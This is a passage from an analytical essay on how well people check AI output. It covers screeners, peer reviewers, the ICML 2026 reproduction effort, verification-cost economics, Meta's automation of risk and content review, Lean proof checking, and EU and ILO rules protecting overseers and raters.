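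These tests don't show whether the raises improved detection, because a fair comparison would need the same concealed objects at the same checkpoints before and after 2001. Detection might have been even worse with the old workforce. Government testers may also know the system's weaknesses better than most attackers do, so 67 failures in 70 tests doesn't mean that 96 percent of all weapons get through. The tests do show that better pay was not enough to make detection reliable, which refutes the simple version of the claim.

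Testing airport checkpoints doesn't improve them unless someone acts on the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a review by Congress's audit office, examined how the TSA chose its own covert tests and what it did with the findings. HSToday, a security news site, reports that GAO staff observed 26 tests and found that the TSA had got better at running them, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed hadn't fully worked.

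### Peer reviewers

Unlike airport screeners, academic reviewers are experts whom other researchers respect. They judge work in their own field, and a bad review can stop a paper. But reviewing earns them little money or reputation, because they usually work without pay and readers of the published paper don't learn their names.

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted 6,352 of 23,918 submissions. Scott says in *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* that this was about double the number accepted the year before, and that the reviewers were still volunteers. The conference named one paper a "spotlight", a mark of distinction, even though a reviewer had reported low confidence because they had not checked all the proofs carefully. A proof in the paper turned out to contain a wrong term.

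That error came to light during a public effort to reproduce the conference's papers with AI agents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised the effort, which ran from 15 July to 2 August (*ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Participants picked a paper, had an agent test its claims and published a logbook of the results. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the organisers' own account, Abubakar Abid reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Later news stories repeated these figures.

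| Result | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 512 | 23% |
| Teams reached conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

The categories overlap. If the 242 papers with conflicting results are all among the 23 percent, as seems likely, teams disagreed about nearly half of that group. The 23 percent is not an error rate for the conference, because participants chose which papers to test and may have preferred suspicious or easy ones. Some of the supposed falsifications were disproved on review. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem, a mismatch between the formula in a paper and the one in its code, and counterexamples that the original experiments had been too short to reveal. Several of the papers' authors confirmed the findings and began making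 corrections.

Under the scoring rules published by Hugging Face (2026), an automatic judge gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, and one point for a small-scale reproduction. Checkers therefore gained nothing by favoring a negative verdict, but they also earned no more for a demanding test than for an easy one that reached a clear verdict.

A user who replied to a post by the runner-up, ProCreations, found 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in some logbooks and falsified in others. One claim covered a range of values that ended at exactly two-thirds. The runner-up's agent tested that endpoint and found that the claim failed. Another agent tested mostly lower values and found that it held. The judge accepted both results because it assessed each logbook on its own evidence. The runner-up and the winner each had more than 350 judged logbooks, so they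 can't have had much time to think about which test mattered most.

Some news stories report these results alongside a separate audit by SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. SAI examined the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, fewer than 1 percent of submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions and reproduced more than 80 percent of the claims in only eight papers. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) uses a different base of 92 papers, each with at least five claims to check. SAI reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 of them, and the article describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce.

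That description is too harsh. Many attempts failed because of missing files or outdated software, and four papers depended on AI models that are no longer available. A claim can be true even if nobody can rerun the code. Other discrepancies are harder to excuse. The main advantage claimed in one paper was that its method trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), but the released version had trained 6.31 percent.

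A smaller study gives better evidence of what reviewers miss, because it sampled papers at random and had people check the results. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 NeurIPS papers with their code. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies in them. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect, and 10 percent either incorrect or trivial. Most discrepancies involved incomplete code or differences between the code and the paper's description. The study doesn't show how often the papers' main conclusions were wrong.

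Objective mistakes also appear in papers' text and equations. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI system to look for errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong calculations. The system flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, and the average for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The rise fits the idea that volunteer reviewers can't keep up with the number of submissions, but papers may also have become longer or more mathematical.

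Prestige doesn't guarantee a careful check. *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences should have a track for refutations and critiques. It lists prominent papers that other researchers have publicly contested, including one that won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022.

Peer review supports the status argument only if "low status" describes the work rather than the person doing it. Reviewers have high standing, which evidently doesn't ensure that they examine every proof. But reviewing brings much less recognition than writing a paper, so a researcher with a free weekend has good reason to write instead.

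Greater recognition still wouldn't have made a full check possible. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the conference's papers at about $8,900, and says 17 would cost more than $100,000 each. At $8,900 each, reproducing all 6,352 accepted papers would cost about $57 million. A volunteer with a few evenings can read an argument and look for obvious faults, but can't rerun experiments on that scale.

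### What carries over to AI output

The patent evidence on time probably transfers best, because examining an application resembles reviewing a long AI report. Both involve reading a plausible document, searching for what it leaves out and putting an objection into words. When a company doubles the number of reports without adding reviewers, it halves the time available for each one, which is roughly what promotion from GS-7 to GS-14 does to an examiner's time per application. The slowest kinds of checking will probably suffer first. A hurried reviewer may still correct the spelling and open a few links but stop asking whether the whole analysis rests on the wrong comparison.

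Slides are more uniform than AI output, so the Pap test cap applies less directly to AI review. Under a limit of 100 items a day, a checker could face far more work with 50-page reports than with one-line code changes.

The way laboratories give feedback on misses is worth copying. When a harm comes to light, their five-year review goes back to earlier slides that might have revealed it. A company could do the same when a client finds an invented citation, by checking other reports that the same model wrote and the same reviewer approved. It should also ask whether the reviewer had the sources and enough time to open them. Otherwise it could blame the reviewer for an error they had no chance to catch, like a screener blamed for something the scanner never showed. Peer reviewers often get no feedback, since nobody is required to tell them that a paper they recommended has failed to reproduce.

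Which remedy will help depends heavily on how rare the errors are. Patent examiners find faults constantly. In the applications that Frakes and Wasserman studied, 72 percent received at least one rejection for obviousness. Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things seldom appear. Reviewers of machine-learning papers miss mistakes mostly because they lack the time and equipment to look for them. Rarity can't be the main reason, because the papers seem to contain plenty of mistakes.

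AI output could resemble any of these cases, depending on the model and the task. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 documents, and spending an extra ten minutes on each, about 167 hours in total, would raise her detection rate from 40 to 60 percent. If 100 documents contain an error, she catches 20 more of them, which takes about eight extra hours per error. If only five do, she catches one more, which takes all 167 hours. At $50 an hour, that error would have to do more than $8,300 of damage to justify the extra time, so a company with a very reliable model might reasonably spend it only on documents where a mistake could be disastrous.

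## Whether scarcity or automation will change who checks

The argument's fourth step holds only if nothing makes up for worse checking, but two economic changes could. If AI makes production very cheap, skilled checkers may become the scarcest people in a firm, and employers would have to pay and respect them more. Software may also take over the checks that people value least, so that it no longer matters how well people do them.

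### Why checkers might become more valuable

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the case for scarcity in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. They argue that machines will be able to do almost anything people can measure, and that growth will then depend on how much of the machines' output people can verify.

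Their model combines two kinds of work. AI agents can do measurable work, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Experienced people do the steering and checking for which no good measure exists, such as judging whether the code solves the customer's problem. The model multiplies the two:

effective labour = (unmeasured steering and checking)^(1 − α) × (measurable work)^α

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much measurable work matters. If α is 0.5 and AI quadruples the amount of measurable work while the experts' hours stay the same, an extra hour of expert checking adds twice as much to effective labour as before. Employers can't escape the shortage just by running more agents, because the formula includes agents' work only where people can afford to verify it. Employers should therefore compete for good checkers, and a firm that looked down on its checkers would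 lose them to firms that respected them.

The prediction doesn't cover all checking, though. In the model, a check that a metric can settle counts as measurable work, and its price falls towards the cost of computing. Scarcity would help a specialist who notices that a report answers the wrong question, but not someone who compares its page numbers with the table of contents. Catalini and colleagues also expect much of the money to go to whoever accepts liability for the output. A large accounting firm could collect that money and still pay little to the juniors who search for errors.

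### Why firms might still skip the check

The same model explains how expert checking could become more valuable while firms buy less of it. It gives the cost of a check as

cost of verifying = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work is good, which might be milliseconds for a coding error and years for an investment. Experience makes the delay matter less because an expert can foresee some problems before they appear.

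Suppose the delay is 10 hours. A check by a novice with an experience score of 1 and a wage of $50 an hour costs $500, while a check by an expert with a score of 4 and a wage of $150 an hour costs $375. If the check is worth $450 to the firm, it hires the expert. But if scarcity pushes the expert's wage up to $250, her check costs $625, and the firm can't justify paying for either. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease". The firm may still use the AI, because that is a separate decision.

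| | The check costs less than it is worth to the firm | The check costs more than it is worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the task more cheaply than a person | "Safe Industrial Zone": the firm uses AI and checks its work | "Runaway Risk Zone": the firm uses AI without an adequate check |
| A person does the task more cheaply | "Human Artisan Zone": people do work that others can afford to check | "Pure Tacit Zone": people do work that nobody can afford to check |

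In the "Runaway Risk Zone", the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the damage, so a check that isn't worth $625 to the firm might be worth far more to a patient or a benefits claimant.

Scarcity may also get worse over time, because people become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and describe it with another formula:

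change in experience = δ × study^γ × practice^(1 − γ) − d × experience

Here δ is the speed at which people learn, d is the rate at which experience fades, and γ is the importance of theory relative to practice. If theory and practice matter equally and AI takes over three-quarters of the practical work, the stock of experience eventually falls by half. Simulated practice could replace what people lose, but if an hour of it teaches half as much as an hour of real work, they need two hours for each hour lost. Someone also has to pay for those hours, whereas junior employees used to earn a wage while learning.

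Employment figures fit the first part of this story. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced work rather than assisting it. *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished in The Star, reports that the number of under-30s working in information and communications technology in Ireland fell by almost a third between 2023 and 2025. These figures measure jobs rather than skill, so it could take a decade to find out whether a shortage of experts follows.

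High pay for experts might not last either. When an expert corrects an AI's answer, the correction can become training data that reduces the need for her. A lawyer who foresees this gains little by refusing the work, because another lawyer will probably take it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Platforms offer professionals $100 an hour or more to rate answers, and AI companies may be paying that much so that they can rely less on scarce experts later.

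### Pay and careers in 2026

The model makes predictions, but it contains no wage data, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Platforms advertise high rates for experts, but not for checking in particular. Job titles are weak evidence, since AI companies mostly call the people who review code "engineers". In its memo on judging engineers by outcomes, Amazon doesn't promise to promote people for the errors they catch.

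The career of Nicholas Bennett, whom Bloomberg interviewed for its article on Ireland, doesn't fit the scarcity argument well. He translated Japanese and French books into English for almost three decades. When machine translation took away that work, he had the knowledge to check its output, and under the scarcity argument, publishers should have competed for him. Instead, in 2024, he joined an annotation team at Covalen, a Dublin contractor that moderates content and trains AI models for Meta. He lost that job in 2026, at 61, and then found a few months of freelance work lightly editing machine-translated books. This is only one case, and readers may be satisfied with lightly edited translations, but it shows that cheap production doesn't guarantee demand for careful checking.

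The same article mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising core engineering jobs in Ireland while Covalen was cutting annotators. Some of those engineers will review code, so the contrast isn't simply between makers and checkers. It would be better to compare what the same lawyer is offered to draft contracts with AI and to find errors in AI-drafted contracts. Promotion files could show whether catching errors helps someone get promoted as much as shipping products does.

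### Buyers who can't recognise good checking

Even a severe shortage may not reward good checkers if clients can't tell them from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose an hour of a good checker's time is worth $100 to a client and an hour of a bad checker's time is worth $40. If half of the checkers are good and the client can't tell which, an average hour is worth $70, so the client won't pay more than that. If the good checkers can earn $80 elsewhere, they will leave, and the client will then pay at most $40 for the bad ones who remain.

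Suppose AI doubles the value of both good and poor checking. The client will then pay up to $140 for an average hour, and the good checkers will stay if their other work still pays only $80. Scarcity has solved part of the problem, but poor checkers get the same pay, so nobody has a financial reason to get better at the job. The good checkers may still leave if AI has also made their other work more valuable.

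Clients for AI review often can't tell careful reviewers from careless ones. Employers could see the difference by planting errors or by consulting a public record of mistakes discovered later. An insurer that had to pay for missed errors would also have a reason to look for good checkers. Without such measures, employers may pay for visible substitutes, such as a famous university or a well-known firm's name. Higher pay might also leave checkers' prestige unchanged, especially if they work through a contractor.

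### Meta's risk reviews and the jobs at Covalen

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has automated more than one kind of checking. Its risk reviewers used to check new features for threats to privacy, children and public debate, and product teams couldn't release an update until the reviewers approved it. Allyn and Bond's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), drawing on internal documents obtained by NPR, reports that the company intended to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews.

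Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements, so the people who make the product now do part of the checking. Other people review a project if it raises new risks or the team asks them to, but not by default. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most people on product teams are not privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

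Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the system's choices, but the documents showed that it was also considering automated reviews for AI safety and risks to young people. In October, The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) relayed a New York Times report on layoffs in the risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. His *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (2026) adds that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, with AI making the first pass in most cases and experts double-checking for accuracy. He gives no error rates for the AI or for the people it replaced, so we can't tell whether the reviews got better.

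Real authority to reject didn't protect these reviewers from automation, though it earlier seemed to be the best protection a checker could have. That authority may even have been a reason to automate their work, since Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and the reviewers could delay a launch.

The jobs at Covalen are closer to the low-status checking that the argument describes. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside vendors. According to RTÉ, Meta said the new systems could take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content". The next month, Covalen told staff that 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, as The Journal reported. A WIRED report reposted by index.vn says the annotators checked AI-generated content against Meta's rules on dangerous and illegal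 material. Eurofound, an EU agency that records large redundancies, attributes the cuts to Meta's strategy of using fewer moderation suppliers. That strategy relies on AI, but a company can also drop a supplier to save money or bring work in-house.

Other cuts have even less certain causes. In Spain, Telus dismissed 2,062 people who moderated content for Meta in 2025. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the company cited the end of its contract, while a union alleges retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, describes platforms that are turning to AI but also moving some of the work elsewhere, so some of the lost jobs may have gone to moderators in cheaper cities rather than to software.

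Meta's plans are also easy to exaggerate. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of the company's content review in June. Its title refers to staff, but *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says the 90 percent refers to the workload, and only for certain formats. If the remaining tenth contains the hardest cases, it could need much more than a tenth of the staff.

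### What AI code reviewers catch

Anthropic reports that after it introduced AI reviewers, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. More comments don't necessarily mean more bugs caught, however. The true error rate may also be higher than the reported figure, because engineers can ignore a mistaken comment without marking it.

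The retrospective test on Anthropic's chatbot site, in which the AI would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed, comes closer to a detection rate. If people catch 60 percent of bugs and the AI catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 73 percent. But if people rely on the AI and their own rate falls to 40 percent, the combined rate falls to 60 percent, which is what people caught alone, though the company may save some time.

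An AI checker may also miss the same bugs as the model that wrote the code. Catalini and colleagues warn that an author and a checker with similar training share blind spots, so a second AI can add confidence without adding much safety. Their model includes a penalty on AI verification for this, but they don't estimate its size. A company could estimate it by planting errors that one model had made, then comparing how many that model and a different one catch. At VG, in Norway, a second model rejects some of the first one's suggestions, so the two don't always agree, but this doesn't show how often both are wrong at once.

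### What a proof checker can settle

Machine checking is strongest in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take a person more than six months. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes outside computer checks that also confirmed the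 result.

Lean can do this because a fairly small program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It applies the same rules to every line, whether a famous mathematician or a language model wrote it, so nobody has to trust the author or stay alert to check the steps.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the Riemann hypothesis in a line or two, but the statement depends on definitions, so a reader must confirm that the function in it is the usual zeta function, that it leaves out the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers, and that it places all the others where Riemann expected them. Lean's conventions can mislead even a careful reader. Subtracting 3 from 2, for example, gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a theorem that contains a subtraction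 can be true without meaning what its author intended. The reader also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom.

This division of labour suits people well because a few experts check a short statement and its definitions while the computer checks millions of lines. The experts' work also draws on the field's central knowledge, which Abbott thought professionals admire.

Most AI output can't be split up so neatly. In the study of silent defects, an agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds. A proof that the code correctly subtracted cancellations from charges would have been valid but useless, because the requirement left out refunds. And nobody can specify in Lean what makes a consultant's advice good.

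### People who check after a machine

An imperfect automatic check can make the next person less attentive. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 42 students in Berlin looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Participants moved a small window over each blurred picture to see its parts clearly, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long.

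Twenty-two of the students worked alone. The other 20 received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter it missed five defects. Those working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

Both groups uncovered about the same area, spent about the same time, and said they had tried hard. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a manager can't detect the problem by recording how long reviewers keep a document open.

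The evidence is modest. The study reports a p-value of 0.029, but its test statistic implies about 0.07 for a two-sided test, which doesn't assume in advance which group will do worse. The participants were students in a laboratory, and the robot only pretended to inspect the boards. *Idle Minds*, which reports experiments on teams of people and AI, found that the effect on people's effort varied. The Berlin researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people who checked chemical products after an almost faultless human colleague also checked less often as time went on.

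The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students found an average of 3.3 of the five it missed. Together they would have found about 98 percent, provided the students left the robot's correct marks alone, compared with about 80 percent for people working alone. If the second group had stayed as attentive as the first, the pair would have missed fewer than 1 percent of the defects instead of nearly 2 percent. Inattention roughly doubled the remaining errors, but the pair still did much better than people working alone. The result would be different if the machine missed half of the defects and people trusted it just as much.

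### Whether low status brings automation too early

Managers who think little of a check may not notice what it catches, and so automate it too soon. But low-status checks are also often the easiest to automate, because they tend to follow written rules, happen millions of times, and leave plenty of past decisions to train on. Companies that automate annotation before legal review could therefore be making a sound engineering decision rather than showing contempt for the work.

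Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it will switch to AI only when the AI has consistently outperformed existing systems in all of its tests. This policy would prevent early automation if the company follows it. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Those are impressive results if they hold up outside the tests.

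The weak point is the comparison with existing systems. Low status could make a check worse and so make it easier for AI to beat. The Journal reports that Covalen workers said their employer had cut their wellness breaks while they did increasingly distressing work, which included pretending to be suicidal so that Meta's model would learn not to respond to such requests. An AI that outperforms exhausted people may still do worse than the same people would with proper breaks. (It also spares them the work, which is a real advantage.)

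By November 2026 some Meta employees thought the change had gone badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that employees said the AI struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta answered that, in its latest tests, the AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations.

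Both accounts could be true. If, for example, human reviewers made 900 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 100 in others, and the AI made 720 and 150, the AI would make 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but 50 percent more in the less widely spoken languages. Employees who fear for their jobs have a reason to emphasise the failures, and Meta has a reason to publish the average. Error rates for each language would do much to settle the dispute.

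Even if Meta did automate too early, that wouldn't show that low status was the reason, because its risk reviewers and its contractors' annotators had very different standing and it automated the work of both. A better test would compare many kinds of checking work at the point when companies handed them over to AI. Researchers would record the AI's error rate, the human error rate, the harm done by a missed error and the money saved, and would ask managers beforehand how much they respected each kind of work. If, for example, people made six errors per hundred decisions in two jobs with similar savings and harm, and companies typically replaced the less respected checkers when the AI still made eight errors per hundred but kept the more respected ones until it made three, low status would be a likely cause. If the thresholds were the same, we couldn't learn anything about respect from the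 order in which companies automated the jobs. Companies that test AI against their own reviewers before switching, as Meta says it does, should already have most of these numbers.

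## Laws and workplace rules that could protect the quality of checking

Governments and employers can try to help people check AI output well, and different remedies address different problems. Protection from dismissal helps a reviewer who sees a mistake but is afraid to act on it, while a smaller workload helps one who doesn't have time to look. Researchers have tested very few of these remedies by counting the errors people catch, so the evidence for most of them is indirect.

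### Authority

The European Union's AI Act tries to give overseers power over "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit payment. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can understand and override its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

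For an official who reviews an AI system's recommendations to refuse benefits, competence presumably means knowing the rules well enough to recognise a wrong refusal. Training should teach her where the system tends to fail, and authority lets her grant the payment against the system's recommendation. Support could include the applicant's full file and enough time to read it. Jarmak notes that a reviewer may appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence she needed, so a deployer that shows the official only a score and a button has probably not supported her.

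The Act sets no numerical requirements for any of this, and its duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for systems built into products such as medical devices. The amendment didn't change the sentence about competence, training and authority, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

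*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made these changes, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. It also softens companies' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Companies now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. An employer could meet the new duty by giving its reviewers a short online course.

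Nobody can yet measure whether Article 26 improves detection. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that EU law doesn't deal properly with the quality of oversight or with the overseers' place in an organisation. The EDPS's test is more demanding. It counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the system's decisions, which rules out a "symbolic gesture". A regulator could apply this test by sampling the official's cases and checking how often she changed the result and whether she was right. That would cost more than inspecting her job description, which can't show whether her oversight is only nominal.

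How quickly an overseer can act matters too. *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*, a guide from the compliance website Agent Liability EU, argues that oversight isn't effective if stopping the system requires approval from three levels of management. This is the site's advice, not the text of the Act, but it seems right.

Article 26 has a more serious gap, because it doesn't protect the official if her managers dislike how often she overrules the system. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does protect some overseers. It covers companies such as Uber that use software to assign and manage people's work. Article 10 requires these companies to have enough staff to oversee the software's decisions and to give those staff the authority to override them. The directive protects the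 overseers from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing this job. It also allows only a human to decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

A rule that bars employers from punishing checkers for overriding software comes close to giving them legal authority to reject its output. Suppose an employee of a delivery app reinstates ten couriers a day whom the fraud software flagged for removal. Her employer can't punish her for it, even if the reinstatements are expensive. The main objection is that she may find it hard to prove why she lost a promotion or why her contract wasn't renewed.

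Such overseers seem to have plenty of errors to catch. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But if the true share is even half as large, an overseer with time to read the cases could prevent many unjustified deactivations.

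Only four of the 27 EU states wrote the Platform Work Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Germany had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

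A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law implements it, so in most of the EU the employee who reinstates couriers can't rely on Article 10 yet. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for the delay. Simet and Bacciarelli mention that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late. Such fines take years, and none of the money goes to the overseers.

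Article 10 is also narrow in scope, protecting only people who oversee software that manages platform workers. It would not help a rater who says a chatbot's answer is dangerous or an engineer who blocks an AI-written code change. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems at work* describes a proposal to require human oversight of all such management decisions, in any workplace. That would reach many more employers, but it would still cover only decisions about workers, not the reports or code that AI produces.

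### Pay and conditions

Raters could gain more from a treaty that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) reports that the treaty passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, and covers online tasks such as data labelling.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193, requires governments to make sure platforms pay workers on time and in full, explain any deductions, and tell workers how software monitors them. Workers can ask for a written explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect their work, and for a review if they lose pay or access to their account. Platforms must involve people "appropriately" in both the explanation and the review.

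These rights might let raters correct some mistakes in how platforms grade them, but they have gaps. The right to an explanation applies to decisions an automated system generates, while the specialist on Outlier lost marks because another person disagreed with her. The convention guarantees a minimum wage only to employees and asks governments to consider it for everyone else. It doesn't limit how fast people must work or let them challenge a bad instruction. After consulting employers and unions, governments may also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where they see substantial problems.

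The convention comes into force 12 months after two countries register their ratification, so it can't take effect before June 2027. As the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform economy?* explains, it binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it, so it is unlikely to help American raters soon. Human Rights Watch says the conference ran out of time to finish a companion document with detailed guidance. In *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026*, De Stefano sees significant compromises in the text but also a binding foundation for national laws, lawsuits and collective bargaining.

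The table shows how the three sets of rules would apply to some typical checkers.

| Checker | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive | ILO Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who reviews AI recommendations on benefits in the EU | Yes, from December 2027 | No | No |
| Delivery app's employee who decides on couriers' accounts in the EU | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, including protection from dismissal, once national law implements it | Platforms must involve a person, but that person gets no special protection |
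| Freelance rater on a platform, working in the EU | No | Protected as a worker, but not as an overseer | Protected as a worker, if the country ratifies |
| Freelance rater on a platform, working in Kenya | No | No | Protected as a worker, if Kenya ratifies |
| Engineer who reviews AI-written code, or specialist who reviews an AI-written report | Usually no | No | No |

A rater employed by an ordinary contractor may not be covered by either the directive or the convention, because each defines a platform partly by its use of automated systems to manage or make decisions about workers. But Article 3 of the directive requires states to give people who work for a platform through an intermediary the same protection as those who deal with it directly.

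Voluntary sourcing standards can reach countries that don't ratify the relevant treaties. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, published *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*, which advises buyers on pay, pilot projects, instructions and communication with workers. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and whether workers have a collective voice.

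Pilots are probably the most useful of these for quality. If a buyer asks 20 raters to try a task before the project starts, it can use their times to set the time limit and find out which instructions they misunderstand. A pilot might have revealed the problem with the instructions that the fact-checker in Florida blamed for most of the poor work on Google's project. Because the standards are voluntary, a buyer can drop them when it's in a hurry, or replace a contractor that follows them with a cheaper one. A company can also comply with every item and never learn whether its raters catch more errors.

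Unions and workers' associations ask for higher pay, paid waiting time, mental health care and looser non-disclosure agreements. These demands are fair, but their effect on error detection is less clear. Experiments have not found that higher pay reliably makes people more accurate at a task they have already accepted, although it may attract and keep better raters. More time per task seems the demand most likely to improve ratings directly. At $15 an hour, a five-minute rating costs $1.25 in wages, so doubling the time for a million ratings would add $1.25 million. A company that buys ratings and spends billions on computing can afford that more easily than a contractor can, which is a reason to make the buyer responsible for the time limit.

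### Planted errors

An employer can find out who is checking carefully by planting errors, but not by improving conditions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied this method in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, for raters who choose the better of two AI answers. They call a planted question with a known answer a "golden question". The procedure has five steps.

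1. The company picks questions whose answers are almost certain. It can use a reward model to find pairs where one answer is clearly better, then ask experts to confirm them.
2. It mixes these questions into the ordinary work, in the same format.
3. The rater answers everything without knowing which questions are plants.
4. The company scores only the plants and uses the score to estimate how attentive the rater was.
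5. It pays everyone a basic wage and adds a bonus for those who reach the pass mark.

The number of plants matters because a careless rater can pass by luck. In one model that Liu, Cai and colleagues discuss, a rater either pays full attention to a question or tosses a coin. Suppose a careful rater pays attention 90 percent of the time and a careless one 50 percent, and that anyone who pays attention gets the plants right. Since half of all guesses are correct, the careful rater will get 95 percent of the plants right on average and the careless one 75 percent. The table shows how often each would pass with a pass mark of 90 percent.

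| Planted questions | Correct answers needed | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 91% | 24% |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 9% |
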